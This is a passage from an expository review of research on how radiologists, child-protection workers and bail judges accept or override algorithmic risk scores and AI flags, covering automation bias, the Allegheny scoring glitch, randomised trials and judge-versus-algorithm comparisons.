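That is about nine times the rate for AI-only flags in the Swedish trial, but the two groups of exams differ. The Swedish AI flagged 5.5% of all exams, so its flags included many less suspicious exams. An AI-only flag there also meant that both radiologists had cleared the exam, whereas the German alert could appear to one radiologist when the other had already seen the problem. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them without the alert.

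The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the outcome for those women is unknown. About 7 of them had cancer if it was as common among them as in the whole AI group, and about 220 did if it was as common as among the women whose alerts the radiologists accepted. The true number is probably between the two, because the radiologists likely rejected the least convincing alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that two to three years of follow-up will help show whether the rejections prevented needless recalls or missed cancers.

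An alert that leads to a confirmed cancer counts as correct, but it may also lead to treatment that the woman did not need. Of the 204 cancers found through alerts, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and that in some women would never cause harm. This condition made up only 19% of all cancers in the study.

### Interval cancers as a check on dismissals

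Follow-up will show how many women developed cancer after radiologists dismissed the AI's flag, but not how many of those cancers a reviewer could have seen. Some cancers grow quickly after a mammogram that showed no sign of them. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 of the women (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

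An AI flag on an earlier mammogram does not prove that the cancer was visible either. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a similar review of 46 interval cancers from screening that takes X-rays from several angles. The AI had marked the site of the later cancer in 35% of cases and only the wrong place in 24%. An analyst who checked only whether the AI had flagged the woman would count both groups as cancers the AI had found. To count mistaken dismissals fairly, the analyst has to compare the AI's marks with the site of the cancer, as Warren and colleagues did, and should allow for flags that would have been right by chance.

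Comparing the interval cancer rates of whole programmes avoids judging each image in hindsight. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which one radiologist read the exams the AI scored as low-risk and the high-risk ones received extra scrutiny. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. These rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 women, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial gives good evidence that radiologists using the AI did not miss more cancers than pairs working without it. It does not show whether they dismissed the right flags, because the interval cancer rate also depends on cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists noticed.

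Radiologists can check a flag much sooner with a different kind of scan than by waiting for follow-up. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI rated as high-risk. Those who had an additional MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" seen in those who did not. If a radiologist cannot see what led to a high score, looking at the same mammogram again may add little, but a scan that works on different principles can reveal a cancer that the mammogram does not show.

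### Radiologists who follow a wrong rating

The best-known evidence that radiologists accept an AI's mistakes comes from a 2023 paper, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

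| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too high.

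The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages to practice, because no real AI was involved and 12 errors in 40 is an artificial rate. The first ten suggestions were also all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. In actual screening, radiologists have more reason to doubt it, because most flags are false alarms. AI flagged 3,002 exams in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, and 217 of them led to a cancer diagnosis, so about 93% of the flags did not. Radiologists who see that many false alarms could reasonably become much harder to persuade than those in the experiment, which may be why one body of research finds too much reliance on AI and the other too little.

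Experience protected readers more fully in a later experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI marks, but in 23% of readings with false marks. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

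Newer work with real mammography software suggests that experienced readers are more likely to be misled when the AI misses a cancer than when it raises a false alarm. In *Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Where the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's images, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it.

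The way the software displayed its results may explain why a false mark made readers less likely to recall a healthy woman. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 and showed the score. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when they read it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. A low number beside an area that already worried them may have reassured them. There were only 14 such cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The London arbitrators saw marks without scores, so they could not have told a weak suspicion from a strong one in this way.

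Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same tendency to dismiss in a larger set of cases. Three Swedish radiologists double-read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and later with its scores and marks. With the AI, they caught 75% of the cancers instead of 81%, but correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women instead of 67%. The AI helped them tell the two groups apart, as d′, the signal detection measure of discrimination, rose from about 1.3 to 1.75, but it also made them more reluctant to recall anyone.

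The radiologists followed the AI mainly when it gave them a reason to dismiss their own suspicions. After seeing its results, they changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. About a third of the 168 changes were mistakes, because the woman had cancer. The AI's threshold had been set for ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, and it was too strict for a group in which half did.

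## Child-protection workers and a miscalculated risk score

A radiologist and an AI program look at the same mammogram, but a child-protection worker has information that the risk score leaves out, from the phone call reporting that a child may be in danger. The worker has to decide whether to "screen in" the call, which means the agency should investigate the family. If the worker screens out a call about a child who is being abused, the abuse may continue and can be fatal. A needless investigation can distress a family and takes staff away from other children.

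### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its hotline workers a risk score for most calls. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from county records about the children and adults connected with the call. These records cover their ages, earlier child-protection cases, welfare benefits, contact with the criminal justice system, and mental health and addiction treatment.

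For each child, one statistical model estimates the chance that the agency will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, where each step stands for a twentieth of cases. The worker sees the highest score that any child in the family received from either model. The highest of several imperfect estimates tends to be too high, so families with many children should get mistakenly high scores somewhat more often.

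If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call as a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still recommend screening it out, but a supervisor has to approve. This extra step may discourage overrides even when the worker doesn't trust the score. In the experiment with emissions figures, having to type in a correction made people reject fewer suggestions.

### How the glitch created a test

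Until February 2019, a software fault gave the tool zeros in place of some real values, so a parent with several earlier cases could appear to have none. Workers did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records in the county's database. Researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct data, so they knew both the score the worker had seen and the correct one. An experimenter could not ethically give workers wrong scores for real children.

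In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues published an analysis of the calls. In 2022, they reanalysed the calls with statistical models that allowed for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Both analyses left out calls that the law required the agency to investigate. The reanalysis covers 10,946 calls from the tool's first 17 months. The score on the screen was right for 22% of them, too low for 53% and too high for 24%. Most errors were small, but many moved a family across the threshold for a flag.

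| | Recalculated score calls for a flag | Recalculated score calls for no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Worker saw a flag | 891 | 41 |
| Worker saw no flag | 1,958 | 8,056 |

The glitch hid more than two thirds of the flags that workers should have seen and added only 41 that they should not have. It is therefore a much better test of how workers handle scores that are too low than of how they handle scores that are too high. Some mismatches arose instead because the details of a case changed after the call, as can happen when staff identify a different adult as the suspected abuser.

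Workers took the tool into account. In the 19 months before it arrived, they screened in 65% of the calls that would have deserved a flag and 61% of the others. Afterwards, they screened in 77% of the first group and 49% of the second.

### Scores that were too low

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If they had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The extra attention seems to have been justified, because the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band.

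Of the calls that should have been flagged, workers also screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score on the screen was more than 12 points too low.

These results do not show that workers noticed the scores were wrong. The fault replaced real entries with zeros, so it mostly lowered the scores of families with something on record. A worker who read those records would have seen the history missing from the score, and could have reached the right decision without considering the score.

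The 2022 reanalysis supports this reading. Among calls with the same recalculated score, the odds that workers screened in a call were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score had been too low. Workers who corrected exactly for the glitch would have treated these calls alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the glitch did not affect calls at random, and that the families whose displayed scores were too low were probably in more danger than even the recalculated score indicated. Once investigated, these families also had much higher odds that the agency would open or reopen a case.

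### Scores that were too high

Workers were much less successful at catching scores that were too high. In the 2020 analysis, they screened in about 30% of calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, whether the score was correct or too high. The highest band was the only one in which they were clearly less likely to screen in a call when its score was too high. They screened in 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

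Staff therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and about 34% of the correctly calculated ones, a selectivity of about 1.3. Applying these rates to the 2022 counts gives roughly 18 overrides of mistaken flags and 300 of correctly calculated ones, so only about one override in 18 involved a mistaken flag. The difference between 66% and 57% may be due to chance, because in a group of 41 calls the 57% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

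The 2022 reanalysis instead compared the mistakenly flagged calls with similar calls without a flag. The odds that workers would screen in a call were about 2.4 times as high if it had a mistaken flag (p = 0.02, which missed the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01). Investigations that followed a mistaken flag also seemed less likely to lead to a case. De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as a hint of automation bias.

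The two comparisons are compatible. Workers may have rejected mistaken flags somewhat more often than correct ones, while the flag still led them to investigate some families they would otherwise have left alone. But workers also needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged family. Some may have doubted the score and gone along with it to avoid seeking approval, which would not be automation bias in the usual sense.

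Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same imbalance in a larger sample of 14,475 Allegheny calls, after accounting for the allegations, people's ages and other details. Among calls with the same displayed score, workers were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a family if its score was too low, but under 4 points less likely if it was too high. They suggest that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger, and that overestimates may be harder to recognise.

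The high scores may also have needed less correction. In the same analysis, the chance of an investigation rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each extra point on the displayed score. A reduction of just under 4 percentage points would therefore offset an overestimate of about three points, and most errors were small. The glitch shows that workers did less about scores that were too high, but not that they did too little in every case.

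### A correctly calculated score can still be wrong

The recalculated score is only what the tool would have shown without the fault. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a study of a similar tool, reports an AUC of 0.72 for this one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this leaves room for many mistaken high scores even when the inputs are correct. The glitch cannot show whether workers caught those mistakes, and some of the roughly 300 overrides of correctly calculated flags may have corrected them.

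The selective labels problem makes those overrides hard to check, because the agency decides whether to open a case only after an investigation. Placement and repeat reports are also imperfect measures of harm, because they depend on officials' decisions and on what other people notice and report.

A worker may also accept that a score is accurate and still have a good reason to screen out the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that workers weigh other things, such as recent investigations and available resources. They warn against treating agreement with a score as a measure of trust in it.

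Conditions in Allegheny also made errors unusually easy to correct. Workers could search a database that contained the facts the tool had missed, and many had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. The screen showed no explanation of the score. The researchers think a list of its inputs might have revealed the glitch, but might also have persuaded workers that they did not need to open the original records. A reviewer who had seen only the data the algorithm received would have had little chance of noticing the zeros.

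### Senior and newer workers

If workers were able to correct miscalculated scores because they had earlier practice without a score, those who joined after the tool was introduced should have been worse at it. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool's introduction, with 16 newer permanent workers and 49 temporary ones. The three groups handled calls with similar average scores.

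Newer permanent workers followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers did. Each extra point raised their chance of screening in a call by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior workers. Senior workers screened in more calls at any given score, though supervisors may have given them more complicated calls.

But the newer workers compensated for the glitch just as well. Among calls without a flag, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 to 15 percentage points in all three groups. Workers therefore didn't need experience without the tool to make this kind of correction. The newer workers could read the same records, and senior colleagues may have taught them how.

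Experience may have helped. When the score on a flagged call was too high, staff were about 5 percentage points less likely to screen it in if a senior worker had handled it, and no less likely if a newer or temporary worker had. This difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior workers may be better at persuading a supervisor that a family does not need an investigation. The researchers had no good measure of what later happened to the children, so they could not say which group made better decisions overall.

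### A trial that followed children to hospital

Grimon and Mills overcame part of this problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not the agency investigated. They ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county for 17 months from November 2020, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 calls. For each household, the software either showed the child-protection team a score from 1 to 20 or withheld it, and it usually did the same if someone reported the family again.

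The score used mainly past child-protection records to predict whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. There was no mandatory flag, and teams did not have to look at the score. Their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

The hospital results come from the 3,431 children whose families entered the trial in its first year. These children averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries without the score and about 0.15 with it, a fall of 29%. Given the standard error, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 51%. Grimon and Mills chose this one-year sample after planning the trial, but they report that the main results hold for the full sample. Total hospital visits did not clearly change, which suggests that families had not simply become more reluctant to seek care.

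Seeing the score helped teams make better choices among children with similar scores, even though they did not follow it more closely. They investigated about 30% of calls with or without it, and they did not investigate more high-scoring children when they could see it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

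Grimon and Mills also examined the notes from team discussions. Teams that could see the score were more likely to mention siblings and custody arrangements, and to distinguish new concerns from old ones. The score may have saved them from having to summarise a family's history and left more time for the current allegation. Most of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

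The trial also gives the best evidence in this setting on how workers handle high scores. Among children with a score of 20, those left uninvestigated by teams without access to the score later had hospital-recorded harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Teams with access left just as many such children uninvestigated, but harm among them was about 0.44 standard deviations lower than without access (p = 0.07). Across high scores in general, the children that teams with access left uninvestigated fared no worse than average or only slightly worse. When teams saw a high score and rejected it, they seem to have mostly been right to do so. The numbers are small, though, so the size of this improvement is very uncertain.

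### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the result by ranking the children whose scores the teams had not seen and assuming that the agency would investigate the 30% with the highest scores.

Where this rule agreed with the team's actual decision, the researchers used the child's real hospital record. If the team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the researchers assumed that leaving the child alone would have done no harm. This assumption favours the algorithm, since some of the teams' investigations probably protected children. If the rule would have investigated a child whom the team had left alone, the researchers tried a range of assumed benefits, from none to very large.

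Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, as long as the assumed benefit of an investigation was realistic. The difference could be due to chance. The comparison is fair evidence that these teams did not make decisions worse by departing from the score, whereas people working with an AI did so on average in the meta-analysis described earlier. It does not show that the teams would beat an algorithm that could also use the content of the call.

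Following the rule would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the score. Grimon and Mills found no sign that these extra investigations would have made the children better off than they were when teams had the score. Some children in these groups may therefore have scored high more because of frequent contact with public agencies than because they were in danger.

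They also considered a rule, much like the flag in Allegheny, requiring an investigation of every child with a score of 20. This would have increased investigations by about 20%. They expected little benefit, because teams with the score had already found most of the children in that group who needed help.

### When a score changes who gets attention

Supervisors in another trial did shift their attention towards high-scoring children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When they could see a risk score alongside the usual records, the children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements. Little changed for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

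This suggests that the scores were useful on average, but not that the supervisors could tell a mistaken high score from a correct one. They might have reduced later reports simply by giving more attention to every high-scoring child. Later reports are also a less direct measure of harm than hospital visits.

A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), examined a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The effect was small and faded over time.

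These teams seem to have used the score mainly as a reason not to act, like the Swedish radiologists who changed far more readings to normal than to suspicious after seeing the AI's results. A score used this way will rarely cause a needless investigation, but one that is too low could do more damage than such scores apparently did in Allegheny.

### What workers said about scores they rejected

Decision records show how often workers departed from a score but not why. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded soon after the county introduced a score from 1 to 20. Teams discussed 207 reports in these meetings, spending an average of about 12 minutes on each. Randomly selected teams had access to the score and looked at it only after reaching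 a first assessment.

Workers gave three main reasons for discounting a score that disagreed with them:

- They thought it gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns about the parents' substance use.
- They suspected that it exaggerated particular risk factors. In one case they attributed a high score to the parents' alcohol use, although the report said that the parents had been sober for two weeks.
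- They knew about circumstances that it could not take into account. One family's score seemed to reflect allegations against a biological parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight.

Some of these objections describe real broken-leg cases. The teams were right that the tool did not use the current report. But they also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, and the tool did not use those either. They were guessing about alcohol. Training lasted three hours and did not cover the technical details, and some workers admitted they had not read the materials.

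The teams usually offered these explanations after they had made up their minds. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its own assessment. A mistaken high score would therefore have gone unquestioned whenever the team already wanted to investigate, though it would not have changed the decision. Workers also found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number".

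A high score changed the decision in only two cases. A score of 16 led one team to reconsider a report in which nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of a child's cuts. A score of 20 made another team uneasy about screening out an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team contacted colleagues who were already handling an earlier report about the child. Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

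The researchers also found no principled resistance to the tool. Workers didn't describe it as a threat to their expertise, they followed the procedure for consulting it, and some made a game of guessing the score. They knew the researchers were recording them but talked freely about other subjects. Some distrust of algorithms could still partly explain their low use of the score, because nobody tested whether they would have given more weight to the same rating from a colleague.

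The timing of the score may help explain why it seemed to matter more in the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills. Those teams saw it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could influence which facts they discussed. The Douglas County teams saw it after they had formed a view, and then mostly looked for reasons why it was wrong. Showing a score early also makes reviewers more likely to share its errors. The two counties differed in other ways, so only a trial that varied the order within one agency could show which order helps teams catch more mistakes.

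## Judges who depart from bail recommendations

Bail judges often have even less time per case than child-protection teams. They decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail before trial. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit another crime, while a detained one may lose a job before there is a verdict.

Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide bail. A review of research on AI in the courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, in *Man and Machine*) cites an analysis of six such tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The best of them are about as accurate as the Allegheny child-protection tool.

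The tool often turns the score into a recommendation to detain or release, which the judge can override. In a lenient override, the judge releases a defendant whom the tool recommended detaining, which can correct a score that is too high. In a harsh override, the judge detains a defendant whom the tool recommended releasing, which can correct a score that is too low.

### The setting and the sample

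The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main results.

Judges in this city received a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm calculated the scores by adding points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6 and release otherwise, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

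The report also contained private information. It described the charges in detail and gave the defendant's address and telephone number. A pretrial officer could add concerns, such as a threat to a witness. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video link and generally lasted less than five minutes.

The law gave these judges a single aim, which was to release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues, who call both outcomes misconduct, could therefore check the judges' decisions against a clear standard.

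The sample covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

| Algorithm's recommendation | What happened | Cases | Misconduct after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Released (lenient override) | 3,142 | 29% |
| Detain | Detained | 2,721 | Unknown |
| Release | Detained (harsh override) | 3,784 | Unknown |
| Release | Released | 28,208 | 14% |

Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. They still overrode more release recommendations in total, because the algorithm recommended release for most defendants.

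Not all of these overrides were deliberate. A judge can set money bail, which requires the defendant to pay a deposit to leave jail. The researchers counted defendants as released if they paid and as detained if they did not. Of the high-scoring defendants who got out, 82% had been given money bail. Some judges may have set an amount they expected the defendant to be unable to pay, and others may have intended to release a defendant who then could not pay.

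### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Detained defendants cannot miss court or commit a crime in the city, so this setting has the selective labels problem. If the researchers had assumed nothing about these defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed this range by using the way the court assigned cases. The court ran around the clock with rotating judges, so a defendant's judge depended on the time of the arrest. Among defendants heard in comparable shifts, the assignment was close to random. The researchers checked this and found that defendants' recorded features did not predict whether they got a strict or a lenient judge.

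Judges with similar defendants released anywhere from just above 70% to over 95% of them. The results of the most lenient judges therefore give a good idea of what would happen if everyone were released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released, fitted a straight line to the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants scoring below each of a series of cut-offs. For defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%.

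These estimates show how the algorithm would have done at different levels of strictness, so the researchers could separate each judge's skill from strictness by comparing the judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate. The rates will differ only if the judge ranks defendants differently.

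In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 (15%) commit misconduct. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. The judge releases 70 of those, 7 of whom commit misconduct. The judge detains the other 10 and instead releases 10 defendants with higher scores, 5 of whom commit misconduct.

Nobody can observe what the 10 detained low-scoring defendants would have done if released, but other judges' decisions about similar people allow an estimate. Suppose that, among defendants with equally low scores, judges who released 80% saw a misconduct rate of 9%, and judges who released 90% saw a rate of 9.5%. Extending this trend to judges who release everyone gives a rate of 10%. The algorithm's 80 releases would then have led to about 8 cases of misconduct, compared with the judge's 12, so the judge's misconduct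 rate was about 5 percentage points higher.

The same method can be used to compare the judge with chance. If 14% of all 100 defendants would commit misconduct when released, releasing 80 of them at random would lead to about 11 cases. The judge in the example also did worse than that.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had a higher rate of defendant misconduct than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. On average, the judges' rate was 2.4 percentage points higher. If the court had followed the algorithm's ranking and released the same number of people, it would have avoided about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

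The 90% includes a correction for chance, since some judges handled few cases and could look good or bad by luck. Before this correction the figure was 76%. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery, but this result is much less certain. The standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost all judges. The estimate also varies greatly with the type of case and the definition of release. The last row of the table comes from an earlier version of the paper, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022).

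| Analysis | Judges who did worse than the algorithm | Judges who did worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants charged with a felony | 78% | 14% |
| Other defendants | 81% | 80% |
| Money bail not counted as release | Nearly all | 8% |

One reason for this variation is that the algorithm is only slightly better than random selection. If the court had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, about 13.8% would have committed misconduct, compared with 14.7% if it had released the same number of people at random. A judge who does only a little worse than the algorithm can therefore do worse than chance.

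Money bail probably explains much of the rest. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct when released, the rate among those in jail would have been only about 9%, making them safer on average than the people the court released. Money bail could easily produce this result, because it keeps low-risk defendants who cannot pay in jail and frees high-risk ones who can. It is hard to see how a judge trying to predict risk would do the same. When the researchers counted only releases without money bail, very few judges did worse than a lottery, though almost all still did worse than the algorithm. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because they could not tell what a judge who set money bail had intended.

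A randomised trial reached a different conclusion. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports that showing a judge a risk assessment did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies used different tools and measures. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas a measure of correct classifications can also depend on how strict the judge and the algorithm are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe comparisons between judges and algorithms as mixed. Angelova and colleagues' evidence is strong for the mid-Atlantic city they studied, but we cannot assume that nine in ten judges elsewhere would also do worse than their algorithm.

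### Overrides of high scores

The 90% figure covers departures from the algorithm's ranking in both directions. Angelova and colleagues do not give a separate figure for defendants with high scores, who matter most in judging whether reviewers catch mistaken high scores.

Of the high-scoring defendants whom judges released, 29% committed misconduct. Most people with an accurate risk score of 29% would stay out of trouble, so the other 71% of releases cannot all be counted as corrections of mistaken scores. If judges are skilled at picking out the safer defendants in the high-scoring group, the 29% should be lower than the misconduct rate for the whole group.

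We can estimate that rate roughly from the study's other results. If the rate is 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for the 84.5% with lower scores, it must be about 20% for those with high scores. By this estimate, the high-scoring people who were released were riskier than high-scoring defendants overall, the opposite of what skilled overrides would produce. But the estimate is very imprecise because high-scoring defendants are a small part of the total. If the rate for all defendants were 16.2%, about one and a half standard errors higher, the rate for high-scoring defendants would also be 29%. The data therefore give no sign that judges as a whole could spot mistaken high scores, but do not rule it out.

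The researchers did find differences between more and less skilled judges in this group. When a high-scoring defendant was charged with violence against an adult, the more skilled judges were 15 percentage points less likely to release them than an otherwise similar defendant, compared with 3 points for the less skilled judges. The less skilled judges were 11 points less likely to release a high-scoring defendant who had no telephone number, which did not clearly influence the more skilled judges. The more skilled judges also responded more strongly when a pretrial officer recommended overriding the algorithm's advice to detain.

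### What distinguishes the better judges

An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so these judges were not simply lucky. A judge whose early record suggested a misconduct rate 1 percentage point above the algorithm's was on average about 0.7 points above it in the second half.

The data were too noisy to identify exactly which judges belonged to the 10%. To study what sets skilled judges apart, the researchers put a judge in the high-skill group unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. This gave 19 high-skill judges and 43 low-skill ones, so the high-skill group almost certainly includes some judges who did not outperform the algorithm.

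The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and did not differ clearly in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. With so many traits tested, this difference could be due to chance, but when the researchers used a continuous measure of skill, former officers also had clearly higher misconduct rates relative to the algorithm.

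More accurate judges also tended to be fairer. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released white defendants more often, and about two thirds of the judges had an even larger gap in release rates. High-skill judges generally had a smaller gap than the algorithm but did not eliminate it. The low-skill judges were therefore probably not giving up accuracy to treat the two groups more equally.

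### Evidence about private information

The researchers think the better judges made better use of private information. They first showed that the two groups of judges treated the facts available to the algorithm in almost the same way. For example, both were about 2 percentage points more likely to release someone facing a drug charge than the score alone would suggest, and both were much less likely to release someone on probation or parole.

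They then built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from those shared facts. The model shows what the judges' usual habits would have achieved without anything specific to the case. High-skill judges had lower misconduct rates than their model, which suggests that they had useful information the model lacked. Low-skill judges had higher misconduct rates than their model, so they would have done better by sticking to their usual habits.

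Some of the low-skill judges' mistakes are visible in the reports. These judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges, although such an address does little to predict misconduct. They also gave too little weight to the warnings pretrial officers added, which do predict misconduct.

Low-skill judges also seem to have reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant before them. When a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, a different judge had usually released that person. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed (p = 0.06 for the difference). Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants.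 Misconduct among the people released did not clearly fall, so the extra detentions were probably an overreaction.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding on money bail. The low-skill group reported giving more weight to race.

It is less clear what the better judges knew. The researchers coded many of the private facts in the reports, including homelessness, missing telephone numbers and officers' concerns, and added them to the model. These facts explained almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. The judges may have noticed details that the researchers did not code. The conditions they set may also have prevented some misconduct, since high-skill judges were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision.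 In that case, the judges were better at helping defendants, but not necessarily at predicting what defendants would do. Part of the group's advantage may also be the winner's curse, because the researchers selected its members partly for their low misconduct rates in the same data.

### Leniency towards young defendants

The Virginia judges mentioned earlier, who were lenient to young defendants despite high risk scores, were sentencing them, not setting bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened after Virginia courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s for people convicted of non-violent felonies. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders out of jail or prison, so the sentencing form recommended an alternative punishment for anyone who scored below a cut-off.

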